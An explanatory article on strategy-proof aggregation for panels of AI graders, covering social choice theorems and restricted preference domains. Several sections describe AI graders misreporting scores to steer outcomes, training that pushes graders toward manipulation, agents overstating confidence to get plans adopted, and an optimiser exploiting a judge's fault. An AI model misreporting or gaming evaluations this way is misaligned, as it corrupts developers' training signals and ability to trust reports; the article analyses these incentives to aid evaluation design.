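# Getting honest reports from several AI graders: strategy-proof aggregation and restricted preferences

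## What an honest report from an AI grader is

Strategy-proof aggregation comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn the preferences of several parties into one decision. A decision rule is strategy-proof when no party can get a result it prefers by misstating what it wants. Economists developed the idea for voters, committees and bidders. It matters for AI development because developers now rely on other AI systems, often several at a time, for much of the judging of AI outputs, and must then combine verdicts that disagree.

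An AI grader is an AI system that scores or ranks outputs. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" more broadly, for any scoring logic, even a unit test. Questions of honesty arise only for what the guide calls model-based graders. These are usually large language models (LLMs) prompted with the criteria and the output to judge. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, distinguishes three methods: pointwise grading, where the model scores one output at a time; pairwise grading, where it picks the better of two; and checklists, which break one judgement into many small ones.

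A reward model is a grader whose scores are used to train another model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and a developer fits a function, typically a neural network, that scores each output so that the scores predict the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model under training until its outputs score highly. In the variant with AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons by consulting a written list of principles. An AI grader can therefore supply the comparisons or be the finished reward model, and in both roles its judgement shapes the trained model's behaviour.

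### Why developers use panels

Yu reports that LLM judges favour long answers and phrasing like their own, and that researchers got a GPT-4 judge to rank a nonsense "null" response highly by writing it in a persuasive style. Several models from different developers should do better than one if their biases differ. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and approaches certainty, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

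Benchmarks from 2026 follow this practice. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests AI agents on responding to computer intrusions, averages the scores of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini judge, on the grounds that the three differ mainly in strictness. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) averages a Qwen and a Gemini judge. Panels also supply training rewards. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on judges' scores for medical and scientific answers. Training on a plain average of the scores worked no better than training on the best single judge's scores. Giving confident judges more weight and skipping outputs on which the judges disagreed strongly worked better than training on any single judge's scores, on both test benchmarks.

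AI graders mostly lack the independence that Condorcet's argument needs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), using the majority label of 100 human annotators as the standard. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Kohli measured φ = 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Judges may also agree because they share a weakness, such as rewarding verbosity or neat formatting, as Shin and Sala (2026) point out in *VoirDire*.

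None of this involves a misreport. Kohli's nine models had nothing to gain from the labels they gave, and their errors were correlated. Dishonest reporting is a separate problem, and a panel can have both.

### How the reports become one decision

An aggregation rule maps all the graders' reports to one outcome or to a lottery over outcomes. An outcome can be a response to show a user, a grade to record, or a policy, meaning a trained model's whole way of responding.

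The simplest rule is to take the mean score. Voting is the usual choice for verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect". UK AISI's *Model Grading*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, describes a panel that selects a grade only if more than half of the graders return it. If the software cannot parse a grader's answer, it drops that vote but still requires more than half of the full panel to agree, so an item may end up without a score. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* describes plurality voting, which selects the most frequent grade even without a majority. Anthropic's guide also lists a weighted combination that must reach a threshold, and a rule under which every grader must pass the output.

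Points based on rankings are less visible but probably just as common. The Borda count gives an outcome no points from a grader that ranks it last, one point from a grader that ranks it second to last, and so on, then selects the outcome with the highest total. Few developers choose it deliberately, but according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), the ordinary objectives for training reward models on pairwise comparisons implement a voting rule, most notably the Borda count, even where the designers meant to stay neutral about aggregation.

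The choice of voting rule alone can determine the result. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produce a different winner from the same rankings.

### Three graders and three responses

Suppose three graders, A, B and C, score three responses to one prompt, x, y and z, from 0 to 10.

| Grader | x | y | z |
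|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

The mean selects x. A majority of first choices would select y, since B and C both rank y first, and so would the Borda count, by 5 points to 4. The mean differs because it counts margins. A scores x four points above y, while B and C each score y one point above x, so x's total is two points higher.

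Now suppose B prefers y to win. If B reports 0 for x and leaves its other scores alone, the total for x falls from 21 to 14, while y stays at 19, so the mean selects y. Any score for x below 5 has the same effect. B could therefore report (4, 8, 2), which keeps its true order of the three responses and only exaggerates the gap between x and y. C could also make y win by lowering its score for x from 5 to 2. A has no reason to misreport, because its favourite is already winning.

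A might respond to B's zero by reporting 10 for x and 0 for y, so that x wins again by 15 to 14. B can then raise y to 10, and y wins. Once all three graders score x and y at opposite ends of the scale, the result depends only on how many graders prefer each, and the size of their original margins no longer matters.

Whether B's misreport made the decision worse depends on what the scores measure. If they measure value in common units, the panel chose y, worth 19 points, over x, worth 21. If A merely uses a wider range of the scale than the other graders, y may have been the better choice. In either case, the record is wrong. A developer who reads it will believe that B found x worthless, and a reward model trained on it will learn the same error.

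A strict grader that takes two points off every response lowers all the totals equally and doesn't change the winner. This is why *SecRespond* can average a harsh judge with milder ones and keep its ranking of models. Under the mean, a grader gains influence by widening the gaps between its scores.

### Stakes and information

B's score of 7 for x may express how strongly B prefers that x win, or it may express a belief about x, for example that the response is correct with probability 0.7. B can report either one honestly or dishonestly, and the remedies for dishonesty differ between the two.

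A grader with a stake in the outcome may hide its preference, as in the running example. The standard remedies change the rule or attach payments so that the grader gains nothing by hiding it. A grader with information may hide its belief or make no effort to form one, and the remedy is to reward accuracy. If the truth is later known, a proper scoring rule works, because it gives a grader its highest expected score when it reports exactly what it believes. If the truth is never known, as with the quality of an essay, *peer prediction* scores a report by its statistical relation to other graders' reports. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) takes this approach to evaluating AI outputs.

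In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what an agent believes from what it reports. The agent holds a belief q, the probability that its contribution will prove correct given what it knows, and submits a report r. The coordinator sees only r. An agent that believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 is honest, even if it is miscalibrated and turns out right 40% of the time. An agent that believes 0.6 and reports 0.8 has misreported, however good its belief was. Better calibration methods improve q but don't address the gap between q and r.

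It is not obvious what q refers to for a language model. Zhou and colleagues use the confidence the model states before it learns how reports will affect it, and hold that number fixed as the reference. This is a working definition, because that number is itself a report, though one with no consequences for the model. It gives experimenters a baseline for measuring misreports.

One grader can have both problems, and then fixing only the information problem is not enough. Under the Brier score, 1 − (r − o)², where r is the report and o is 1 if the contribution proves correct and 0 if it does not, an agent that shades its report by d loses d² on average. Suppose the coordinator passes on only the most confident contributions, and being among them is worth b to the agent. If the agent's honest report is below the cutoff and a report d higher clears it, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever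 b > ηd², where η is the weight on the accuracy score. With η = 1, exaggerating by 0.05 lowers the expected score by 0.0025, so a benefit of 0.01 is enough to make it worthwhile. Raising η reduces the range of cases where exaggeration helps but never eliminates it, as Zhou and colleagues show, because the agent gains all of b by crossing the cutoff, while the penalty is close to zero when the exaggeration needed is small enough.

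Using a strategy-proof rule for graders with no stake in the outcome is also wasteful. The rule guards against misreporting that these graders have no incentive to do, and it may discard useful information. So it matters a good deal which graders have incentives.

### When a grader has an incentive

A frozen model has no stake of its own in the outcome. If a developer prompts a fixed language model to score x, y and z, nothing about the model changes when y wins. Its scores may still be biased or wrong, and they may even change when the prompt mentions consequences. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Over Content* that judges became more lenient when the prompt said what a low score would do to the judged model. This looks like a habit left over from earlier training, since the judge itself stood to gain nothing.

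Training can create an incentive to misreport, depending on what it rewards. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method for training a judge gives a reward of 1 when the verdict matches a reference label and 0 when it does not. This pushes the judge to match the labels, not to make a particular response win. Suppose instead that a developer rewards grader B whenever the panel selects the response that B's own users like best. Parameter settings that make B give x a 0 will then get more reward than settings that make it give x a 7, so training will move B towards the 0 without any intention on B's part. Rewarding B for agreeing with the panel's final verdict distorts its reports differently, since it favours anticipating A and C over reporting what B would have concluded alone.

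Liu and colleagues weight judges by confidence, which is harmless when the judges are fixed. But if a developer kept training the judges on the panel's results, higher confidence would give a judge more influence, and training would probably push the judges toward it.

A grader's own goal as an agent can also give it an incentive to misreport. Zhou and colleagues consider systems in which several LLM agents contribute evidence or plans, and a coordinator divides limited attention and computing power among them according to the confidence they state. An agent whose goal is to get its own plan adopted has a reason to overstate its confidence, even if the weights never change.

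The remaining source is whoever supplies the grader. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city, that share the cost of fine-tuning one language model. Each group submits a reward model, and values the finished model by the average reward its outputs would earn under the group's true reward model. The provider trains the model to maximize the total of these values, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A group can then usually gain by submitting a reward model that scores its least favoured response lower than the group really does, because the finished model will produce that response less often. The submitted reward model is fixed software with no interests of its own, but it is still a strategic report by the people who chose its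 parameters.

Some grading failures resemble strategic misreporting but have a different cause. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ratings. The optimiser once replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the instructions scored better without the rubric. Here the system being optimised exploited a fault in the measurement. A strategy-proof rule removes a grader's reasons to misreport, but it does not protect a sincere grader from being fooled.

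### The vocabulary of strategy-proofness

A *report* is the scores, ranking or probability a grader submits, and an honest report equals the grader's true scores, ranking or belief. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no grader can ever get an outcome it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. One counterexample is enough to show that a rule isn't strategy-proof, and B's zero is a counterexample for the mean. An and Du define *regret* as the most a grader could gain by misreporting while the others' reports stay fixed. If B's scores measure what each outcome is worth to it, B's regret in the example is 1, the difference between 8 and 7.

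A rule is *unanimous* if it selects an outcome whenever all graders put that outcome first. The mean is unanimous. A rule is *dictatorial* if it always selects the first choice of one fixed grader. *Random dictatorship* draws a grader with fixed probabilities and selects that grader's first choice. If A, B and C are equally likely to be drawn, it selects x with probability 1/3 and y with probability 2/3.

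The *preference domain* is the set of rankings that a grader could truly hold, including those that no grader happens to hold on a given prompt. It matters because classical theorems show that when there are three or more possible outcomes and the domain contains every ranking, only dictatorial rules are both strategy-proof and unanimous.

One useful restricted domain is the *single-peaked* domain, in which the outcomes lie on a line and each grader ranks them lower the further they lie from its favourite on either side. Let x be a terse response, y a medium one and z a long one, and suppose that graders differ only in the length they favour. Four of the six possible rankings can then occur. The two that put y last cannot, because a grader that ranks both extremes above the middle has no single peak. All three graders in the example have single-peaked rankings.

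Two outcomes x and y are *connected* if the domain contains a ranking that starts with x and then y, and another that starts with y and then x. A domain is *linked* if we can list its outcomes so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it. In the length example, x and z never fill the top two places together, so they are not connected and the domain is not linked. A linked domain with only three outcomes must contain all six rankings, but one with more outcomes can leave out many.

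*Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* is a weaker condition than strategy-proofness. It requires honest reporting to be best on average, given the grader's beliefs about what the others will report, rather than best against every possible set of reports from them. "Ordinal" means that this must hold for every utility function that fits the grader's ranking. B ranks y over x over z, so honesty must be best for B whether x is nearly as good as y or hardly better than z.

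## Why honest reporting cannot be guaranteed with three or more outcomes

### Two outcomes

Majority voting between two outcomes is strategy-proof. Suppose each grader on a panel votes for x or y, and the majority wins. A grader that prefers x but votes for y takes a vote from x and gives it to y. This can turn a win for x into a win for y but never the reverse, so the misreport can only hurt the grader that makes it.

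Thresholds other than a half also work. If a response passes only when two thirds of the graders approve it, or all of them, a grader that prefers a pass still gains nothing by voting against it. A rule for choosing between two outcomes is strategy-proof as long as extra support never makes an outcome lose. If the rule must also treat all graders alike and both outcomes alike, and the panel has an odd number of members, majority voting is the only strategy-proof rule, by a theorem in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021).

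With a third outcome, a grader can help its favourite by ranking a weaker rival above a stronger one. In the running example under the Borda count, A ranks x > y > z while B and C rank y > x > z. Honest reports give y 5 points and x 4. If A falsely reports x > z > y, y loses a point and the two tie at 4, so A gets its favourite if the tie-break favours x. According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, the French Academy of Sciences experimented with the Borda count and dropped it because of this weakness. Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

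Plurality voting fails differently, because a grader may get a better result by voting for an option other than its favourite. The same notes give an example from the Roman Senate, in which 102 senators rank a > b > c, 101 rank b > a > c and 100 rank c > b > a. Honest votes elect a, which the group of 100 likes least. If that group votes for b instead, b wins by 201 to 102.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

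One might hope that some cleverer rule avoids both problems. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently that no acceptable rule does. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many graders, and each could hold any strict ranking of the outcomes.
- The rule turns every combination of rankings into exactly one outcome, without using chance.
- There are at least three outcomes, and each of them wins under some combination of reports.
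- The rule is strategy-proof.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is dictatorial. Many versions of the theorem assume unanimity instead of assuming that every outcome can win. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) explains that a strategy-proof rule is unanimous if every outcome can win, so the choice of assumption makes no difference for such rules.

Dropping any one condition makes room for other rules, at a price.

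| Condition to drop | A rule this allows | The price |
|---|---|---|
| At least three outcomes | Majority voting | The panel can only settle yes-or-no questions |
| Every outcome can win | Majority voting between x and y, ignoring z | z loses even if every grader puts it first |
| Any ranking is possible | The median of the graders' favourites, for single-peaked preferences | Honesty depends on an assumption about the graders |
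| No use of chance | Random dictatorship | One grader still makes each decision |
| Exactly one outcome | A shortlist of every grader's first choice | Someone else has to make the final choice |
| Strategy-proofness | The Borda count or the mean score | Some grader will sometimes gain by misreporting |

Of these conditions, a designer can most often question the assumption that any ranking is possible. But not every restriction on rankings helps, because some restricted sets, called linked domains, still permit only dictatorial rules. The theorem also assumes that graders care only about the outcome, so it doesn't cover rules that reward or charge graders separately.

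A designer could also accept a dictator, using one grader and ignoring the rest. This loses little information if the graders mostly make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. But the designer has to know in advance which grader is best. A strategy-proof rule can also still produce bad decisions, because a dictator with a stake in the result will report honestly and get its preferred outcome.

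### The proof for two graders

The proof for two graders and three outcomes is short and shows why one grader must be a dictator. Call the graders A and B, and write xyz for the ranking x > y > z. Each grader has six possible rankings, so the rule has to pick an outcome for each of 36 pairs of reports. Assume the rule is unanimous and strategy-proof.

The proof relies on a property called monotonicity. If the rule selects w, and one grader then changes its report so that everything it ranked below w stays below w, the rule must still select w. Strategy-proofness implies this property. Suppose the rule selected v instead after the change. A grader whose true ranking is the old one must prefer w to v, or it would gain by submitting the new report. So v is below w in the old ranking, and therefore also in the new one. But then a grader whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting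 the old report and getting w, which strategy-proofness rules out.

An outcome therefore can't win if both graders prefer the same alternative to it. Suppose both rank w above v, but the rule selects v. If both graders move w to the top of their reports and leave the rest in order, no outcome moves from below v to above it, because w was already above v. By monotonicity, the rule still selects v. But both graders now rank w first, so a unanimous rule must select w, which is a contradiction.

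Now consider a conflict. A reports xyz and B reports yxz. Both prefer x to z, so z can't win and the rule has to side with one of the graders. Suppose it sides with A and selects x. (If it selects y, the same proof works with B in A's place and y in x's.)

This single decision means that x wins whenever A ranks it first. Suppose B changes its report to yzx, with x at the bottom. Both graders still rank y above z, so the winner is x or y. It can't be y, because a grader B with the true ranking yxz would then gain by reporting yzx. So x wins even though B ranks it last. No other report by B can lower x relative to y or z, so by monotonicity x keeps winning whatever B reports. It also keeps winning if A swaps y and z below it.

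Control over x then gives A control over z. Let A report zxy and B report yzx. Both prefer z to x, so the winner is z or y. It can't be y, because A likes y least and could get x instead by putting x first. So z wins, and by monotonicity z still wins if A changes its report to zyx. Both graders now rank x last and disagree about z and y, and A's first choice wins. This is the original conflict with different letters, so z still wins if B moves it to the bottom, which means z wins whenever A puts it first. Swapping y and z in this argument shows that A controls y as well, so A always gets its first choice and is therefore a dictator.

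The only choice in the proof was whether x or y should win when A reports xyz and B reports yxz. Once the rule picks x, A's top outcome, strategy-proofness and unanimity determine the winner for the other 35 pairs of reports.

The proof also depends on which rankings are possible. Control spread from x to z because A could hold the ranking zxy, which puts y last. In the single-peaked example of response length, y is the medium response and no grader ranks it last, so this step fails.

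### More graders

Adding graders doesn't help. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) extends this kind of argument to a panel of any size. A group of graders is called decisive if an outcome wins whenever every member puts it first. Unanimity means the whole panel is decisive. Ninjbat proves that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

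Suppose we split one member, A, off from the decisive group. Let A and all the graders outside the group rank x first and y last, and let the rest of the group rank y first and x last. Ninjbat shows that the winner must be x or y. If y wins, it does so even though everyone outside the rest of the group ranked it last. A was in the same position when it controlled x in the two-grader proof, and this makes the rest of the group decisive. If x wins, a longer series of changes to the reports shows that A alone is decisive. Either way, the decisive group is now smaller, and repeating the step eventually leaves one grader, the dictator.

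*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* proves the same result another way. A group blocks y with x if y never wins when every member ranks x above y. If a rule is strategy-proof and every outcome can win, the graders shared by any two blocking groups also form a blocking group. Repeatedly intersecting the groups leaves a blocking group of one grader.

*Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (2025) includes a shortcut from Aswal and colleagues for checking a restricted set of rankings. If each outcome comes first in at least one ranking in the set, designers only need to study two graders. When every unanimous and strategy-proof rule for two graders is dictatorial, the same is true for any larger number.

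### Why numerical scores do not help

The theorem also applies to rules that use scores. Scores contain more information than rankings, but a strategy-proof rule can use only the order in which they put the outcomes. Suppose the other graders' reports are fixed, and two score sheets from B put the outcomes in the same order but lead to different winners, w and v. Both sheets rank the same one higher, say w. If B's honest sheet were the one that leads to v, B could submit the other sheet and get w, so the rule would not be strategy-proof.

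This is also why the mean score fails with only two outcomes. In the running example, B's report of 0 for x changed the winner from x to y, and z did not affect the result. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) discusses a related result by Kikuchi and Koriyama, who studied groups that choose between two alternatives by adding up weighted scores. Each group does best by putting all its weight on one alternative, whatever the others do. But when every group does this, they all end up worse off than under another arrangement they could have adopted.

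Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers reports of any form, while Satterthwaite's proof dealt with rankings, as *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (2012) notes. A report could be a set of approvals, a written critique or a plan for several rounds of debate. Suppose that for every ranking a grader might hold, it has a report that serves it best whatever the others do. A designer could then build a second rule that asks graders only for their rankings and submits the best reports for them. Giving one's true ranking is always best under this second rule, so the rule is strategy-proof and, with three or more possible outcomes, has a dictator. The original rule must therefore also let one grader force any of those outcomes.

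With richer reports, a grader may be able to act strategically without appearing to lie. Suppose graders approve as many responses as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. B ranks y > x > z. If the close contest is between y and x, B should approve only y. If it is between x and z, B should approve x as well. Both reports are consistent with B's ranking, but B can't tell which is better without predicting what A and C will do. That gives B a reason to spend effort modelling the other graders instead of judging the responses.

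### What lotteries allow

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) examines rules that turn rankings into a probability for each outcome. Graders must then compare lotteries, so it matters how much they like each outcome. Gibbard calls such a rule strategy-proof only if ranking honestly maximizes a grader's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits its true ranking.

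Gibbard gives three examples of strategy-proof rules, all of which he calls unattractive. The first is random dictatorship, with every ballot equally likely to be chosen. The second draws two outcomes at random and holds a majority vote between them. The third flips a coin to choose between these two methods. His theorem implies that no strategy-proof rule of this type is much better, because each is a random mixture of rules that depend on only one grader's report and rules under which only two fixed outcomes can ever win.

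Requiring unanimity leaves only random dictatorship. Suppose the mixture included a rule that can select only x or y. If every grader put z first, the mixture would still select x or y whenever that rule was drawn, so it would not be unanimous. The example of drawing two outcomes fails for this reason, because with three outcomes the draw leaves out everyone's favourite a third of the time. The mixture can therefore contain only rules that each depend on one grader's report. When everyone puts x first, each of these rules has to select x, so it must also select x whenever its one grader puts x first, whatever the others report. Each rule is therefore a dictatorship, and drawing among them is random dictatorship.

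Random dictatorship gives every grader some influence, but it can miss a compromise that every grader would prefer. Suppose A values x at 10, y at 9 and z at 0, while B values z at 10, y at 9 and x at 0. If the rule draws each grader half the time, both expect a value of 5. Selecting y for certain would give both of them 9, but random dictatorship never selects y because neither grader puts it first. Gibbard proved that if a rule must never choose a lottery when another would be better for every grader, only an ordinary dictatorship is strategy-proof. When the graders are reward models, how much value random dictatorship loses depends on which true scores the models could have.

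Combining lotteries with scores or other kinds of report doesn't avoid the theorem either. Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extended the analysis to any form of report, as long as the number of possible reports is finite.

B has a say only when A is indifferent among several top outcomes. B can then choose among them, and neither grader can gain by misreporting. Gibbard calls this a serial dictatorship. It could be useful when A only gives pass or fail grades, since many responses will pass and B's ranking of them will then decide which one is chosen.

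### Sets of winners

When a panel chooses a shortlist instead of a single winner, whether a grader gains by misreporting depends on how it compares shortlists. An optimistic grader judges a shortlist by its best outcome, and a pessimistic grader judges it by its worst. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem (2000) applies to rules that treat all graders alike and can select each of three or more outcomes as the only winner. If neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic grader can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the shortlist must always include every grader's first choice.

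The simplest such rule returns exactly the graders' first choices. In the running example these are x and y, and the method used to choose between them can restore the incentive to misreport. Suppose the winner is drawn from the shortlist with equal probability, A puts x first and B puts y first. C values y at 10, z at 9 and x at 0. If C honestly names y, the draw is between x and y, and C expects 5. If C names z, the draw is among all three, and C expects about 6.3. Naming y does not help C because B has already put y on the list. Under random dictatorship, C's support would have raised the probability of y from 1/3 to 2/3. This supports Gibbard's view that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties is manipulable without specifying how to break them.

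Honest reporting is easier to guarantee when a panel has to pick a fixed number of responses and each grader only distinguishes acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Selecting the responses with the most approvals, with ties broken in a fixed order, is then strategy-proof for graders that want as many acceptable responses in the set as possible. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) compares a range of rules for this task, and only this one passes any of its tests for strategy-proofness. But a majority with similar tastes can fill every place, and even weak guarantees of proportional representation are incompatible with strategy-proofness. The strategy-proofness result also depends on graders having no preferences among the responses they approve, which is doubtful for a grader that could have scored them from 0 to 10.

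### Full rankings

A panel may also have to rank all the responses, for example to produce a leaderboard or training data. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) asks whether honest reporting is easier to secure in this case. He assumes that each grader prefers output rankings closer to its own, as measured by the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of responses that two rankings put in opposite orders.

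The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the reports. It seems well matched to graders with these preferences, and it is strategy-proof with three or fewer outcomes if it breaks ties suitably, but not with four. In Lederer's example, five voters rank a, b, c and d, and one voter's true ranking is b > c > d > a. Honest reports lead to d > a > b > c, which differs from that voter's true ranking on four of the six pairs. If the voter swaps b and c in its report, the rule returns c > d > a > b, which differs from the true ranking on only three.

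Lederer's main theorem shows that other rules share the Kemeny rule's problem. No anonymous and unanimous rule is strategy-proof if there are at least five outcomes and an even number of graders, or four outcomes and a number of graders divisible by four. A rule is anonymous if it treats all graders alike, and unanimous if it places one outcome above another whenever every grader does. To prove the theorem, Lederer wrote the conditions as a logical formula and had a computer show that nothing satisfies it. For two graders and five outcomes, the formula has more than 59 million clauses. He also had the whole theorem verified in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof.

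The theorem doesn't cover panels of three or five graders ranking four outcomes, where the computer found rules that meet all the conditions. With five or more outcomes and an odd panel of at least three, the impossibility returns under a stronger condition, that one outcome must rank above another whenever all graders but one agree that it should. This condition is mild for a panel of 21 but severe for a panel of three. Anonymity also matters more here than in the choice of a single winner, because Athanasoglou and colleagues constructed rules that are strategy-proof, unanimous and not dictatorial but that treat graders unequally. The result also assumes that graders compare output rankings by Kemeny distance, which a grader that cares mostly about which response comes first would not do.

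### Is manipulation too rare or too difficult to matter?

Under all these theorems, a rule fails if even one profitable misreport is possible. People who use manipulable rules often reply that opportunities for profitable misreports are rare, that finding them requires information voters lack, or that computing them is too hard.

A voter is much less likely to have a chance to gain by misreporting in an election with a million voters than on a panel of three. Suppose three graders each hold one of the six rankings of x, y and z with equal probability, plurality voting decides, and x wins a three-way tie. A grader can gain by misreporting only if all three have different favourites, which happens in 48 of the 216 possible combinations. In that case, if the grader that favours y likes x least, it gains by voting for z. Likewise, the grader that favours z gains by voting for y if it likes x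 least. At least one of them can gain in 36 of the 48 combinations, so a grader can gain by misreporting on one prompt in six. Real graders agree more often than random ones, which lowers the figure, but a training run with hundreds of thousands of prompts could still give graders many chances to gain.

The definition of strategy-proofness allows for a grader that knows all the other reports, which is usually unrealistic. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* defends this assumption as reasonable for small groups and as cautious otherwise, because a designer can't know what a manipulator will find out. Graders that a developer trains on the panel's past decisions may learn a lot about how the others tend to report. Under the mean score, a grader needs hardly any of this information to manipulate the result. If it cares only about x and y, it can give its favourite 10 and the other 0, and this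 never does worse than honest scores.

Some researchers have tried to prevent manipulation by finding rules under which computing the winner is easy but computing a successful manipulation is hard. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) belongs to this line of work. Such hardness results usually describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with the number of candidates or voters. A grader that ranks three responses has only six possible reports, and one that ranks five has 120, so a computer can try them all. The defence is more plausible if the panel ranks 50 responses at once, but a manipulator only needs a misreport that gives it a better result than honest reporting, and ranking the strongest rival to its favourite last is an obvious one to try.

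Computational hardness also offers little protection when a developer optimises a grader to win, as in the earlier case of grader B and its users' favourite. Training only has to find habits of reporting that help the grader win on average, and the grader can then use them in later decisions without solving the manipulation problem again for each prompt. This argument is based on how reinforcement learning works in general, not on an experiment with graders and hard-to-manipulate voting rules, but it is still a good reason not to rely on hardness for such a grader.

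For rules that output rankings, there is also no general guarantee that misreporting gains too little to be worth the effort. Lederer measured a grader's utility by the number of pairs of outcomes that the output ranks in the same order as the grader does, and calculated the largest factor by which a misreport can multiply that utility. For the Kemeny rule with ten outcomes, the factor is between 35 and 45. The factor has no limit for the Borda count and other rules that assign points by position, because a grader that agrees with the output on no pair can sometimes gain by misreporting. The best rule he found orders outcomes by the worst position that any grader gives them, and its factor with ten outcomes is 8. These are worst cases, and typical gains may be much smaller.

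## How to check whether the graders' possible preferences are narrow enough

If a designer can rule out enough of the graders' possible rankings, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem may no longer apply, and there may be a strategy-proof rule that depends on more than one grader's report. But it also matters which rankings are ruled out, because the same impossibility can hold even when few rankings remain.

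Take four outcomes, w, x, y and z, which have 24 possible rankings. Each domain in this table contains only eight of them.

| Domain | Rankings | Unanimous, strategy-proof rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | wxyz, xwyz, xywz, xyzw, yxwz, yxzw, yzxw, zyxw | The median of the favourites, among others |
| Separable | wxzy, wzxy, xwyz, xywz, yxzw, yzxw, zwyx, zywx | A majority vote on each of two questions, among others |
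| Circular | wxyz, wzyx, xwzy, xyzw, yxwz, yzwx, zwxy, zyxw | Only dictatorships |

In the separable domain, w might be a plain response, x the same response with a citation, z with a warning, and y with both. Each grader judges citations and warnings independently, so a grader that likes the plain response best likes the one with both additions least. The panel can vote on each question separately, and no grader gains by misreporting on either. Swapping the last two places in every separable ranking gives the circular domain, where every unanimous and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. Economists call such a domain a dictatorial domain.

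### Linked domains

*Dictatorial Domains* (Aswal, Chatterji and Sen, 1999; journal version 2003) proved that every linked domain with at least three outcomes is dictatorial. Two outcomes are connected if they can fill the top two places in either order. A domain is linked if its outcomes can be ordered so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it.

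The proof again needs only two graders, A and B. With A's report fixed, B's options are the outcomes that B can bring about. Under a strategy-proof rule, B always gets the option it ranks highest. A's first choice is always an option, because it wins by unanimity if B also ranks it first. A is a dictator if B never has any other option.

If x, y and z are all connected to one another, B's options among these three depend only on which of them A puts first. To see why, suppose two reports by A both start with x, but only one leaves y open to B. If B ranks y first and x second, that report leads to y and the other leads to x. If A's true ranking is the one that leaves y open, A would gain by submitting the other, since A prefers x to y.

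B also can't have exactly two of the three outcomes as options. Suppose A ranks x first, and B can get x or z but not y. Only A's first choice affects B's options, so we can assume A ranks y second. If B ranks y first and z second, B gets z. But A prefers y to z and could get y by falsely ranking it first, because both graders would then agree on it. So B can get either only A's favourite or any of the three outcomes. A similar argument shows that the same case holds whichever outcome A ranks first, so one grader always determines the outcome.

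That control spreads to any further outcome with two connections. Suppose A controls x and y, and w is connected to both. Suppose also that A ranks w first and x second, while B ranks y first and w second. A can force x when B puts y first, so A must get either w or x. If A got x, B would gain by putting w first, because the graders would then agree on w, which B prefers to x. So A must get w, and a few more steps of this kind show that A controls w whatever B reports. The argument needs both connections, one for A's ranking and the other for B's. If y were the only outcome that ever came second to w, A would fall back on y, which is B's favourite, and B would have no reason to misreport.

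These steps use only the top two places in each ranking, which is why so few rankings are enough. The smallest linked domain on m outcomes has one connection for the first pair and two for each later outcome, or 2m − 3 in all. Each connection takes two rankings, so the domain has 4m − 6 rankings. For four outcomes, that is 10 of the 24 possible rankings, a figure that *Further Results on Dictatorial Domains* (Pramanik, 2014) confirms. For ten outcomes, it is 34 of more than 3.6 million.

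### Running the check

Yang (2017), in *Recognizing Linked Domain in Polynomial Time*, gives a procedure whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem:

1. List every ranking that a grader could truly hold.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each outcome, and join two points if the outcomes are connected.
3. Start a list with any joined pair. Keep adding outcomes that are joined to at least two outcomes already on the list.
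4. If the list takes in every outcome, the domain is linked. If it gets stuck, start again from another pair. If every pair gets stuck, the domain is not linked.

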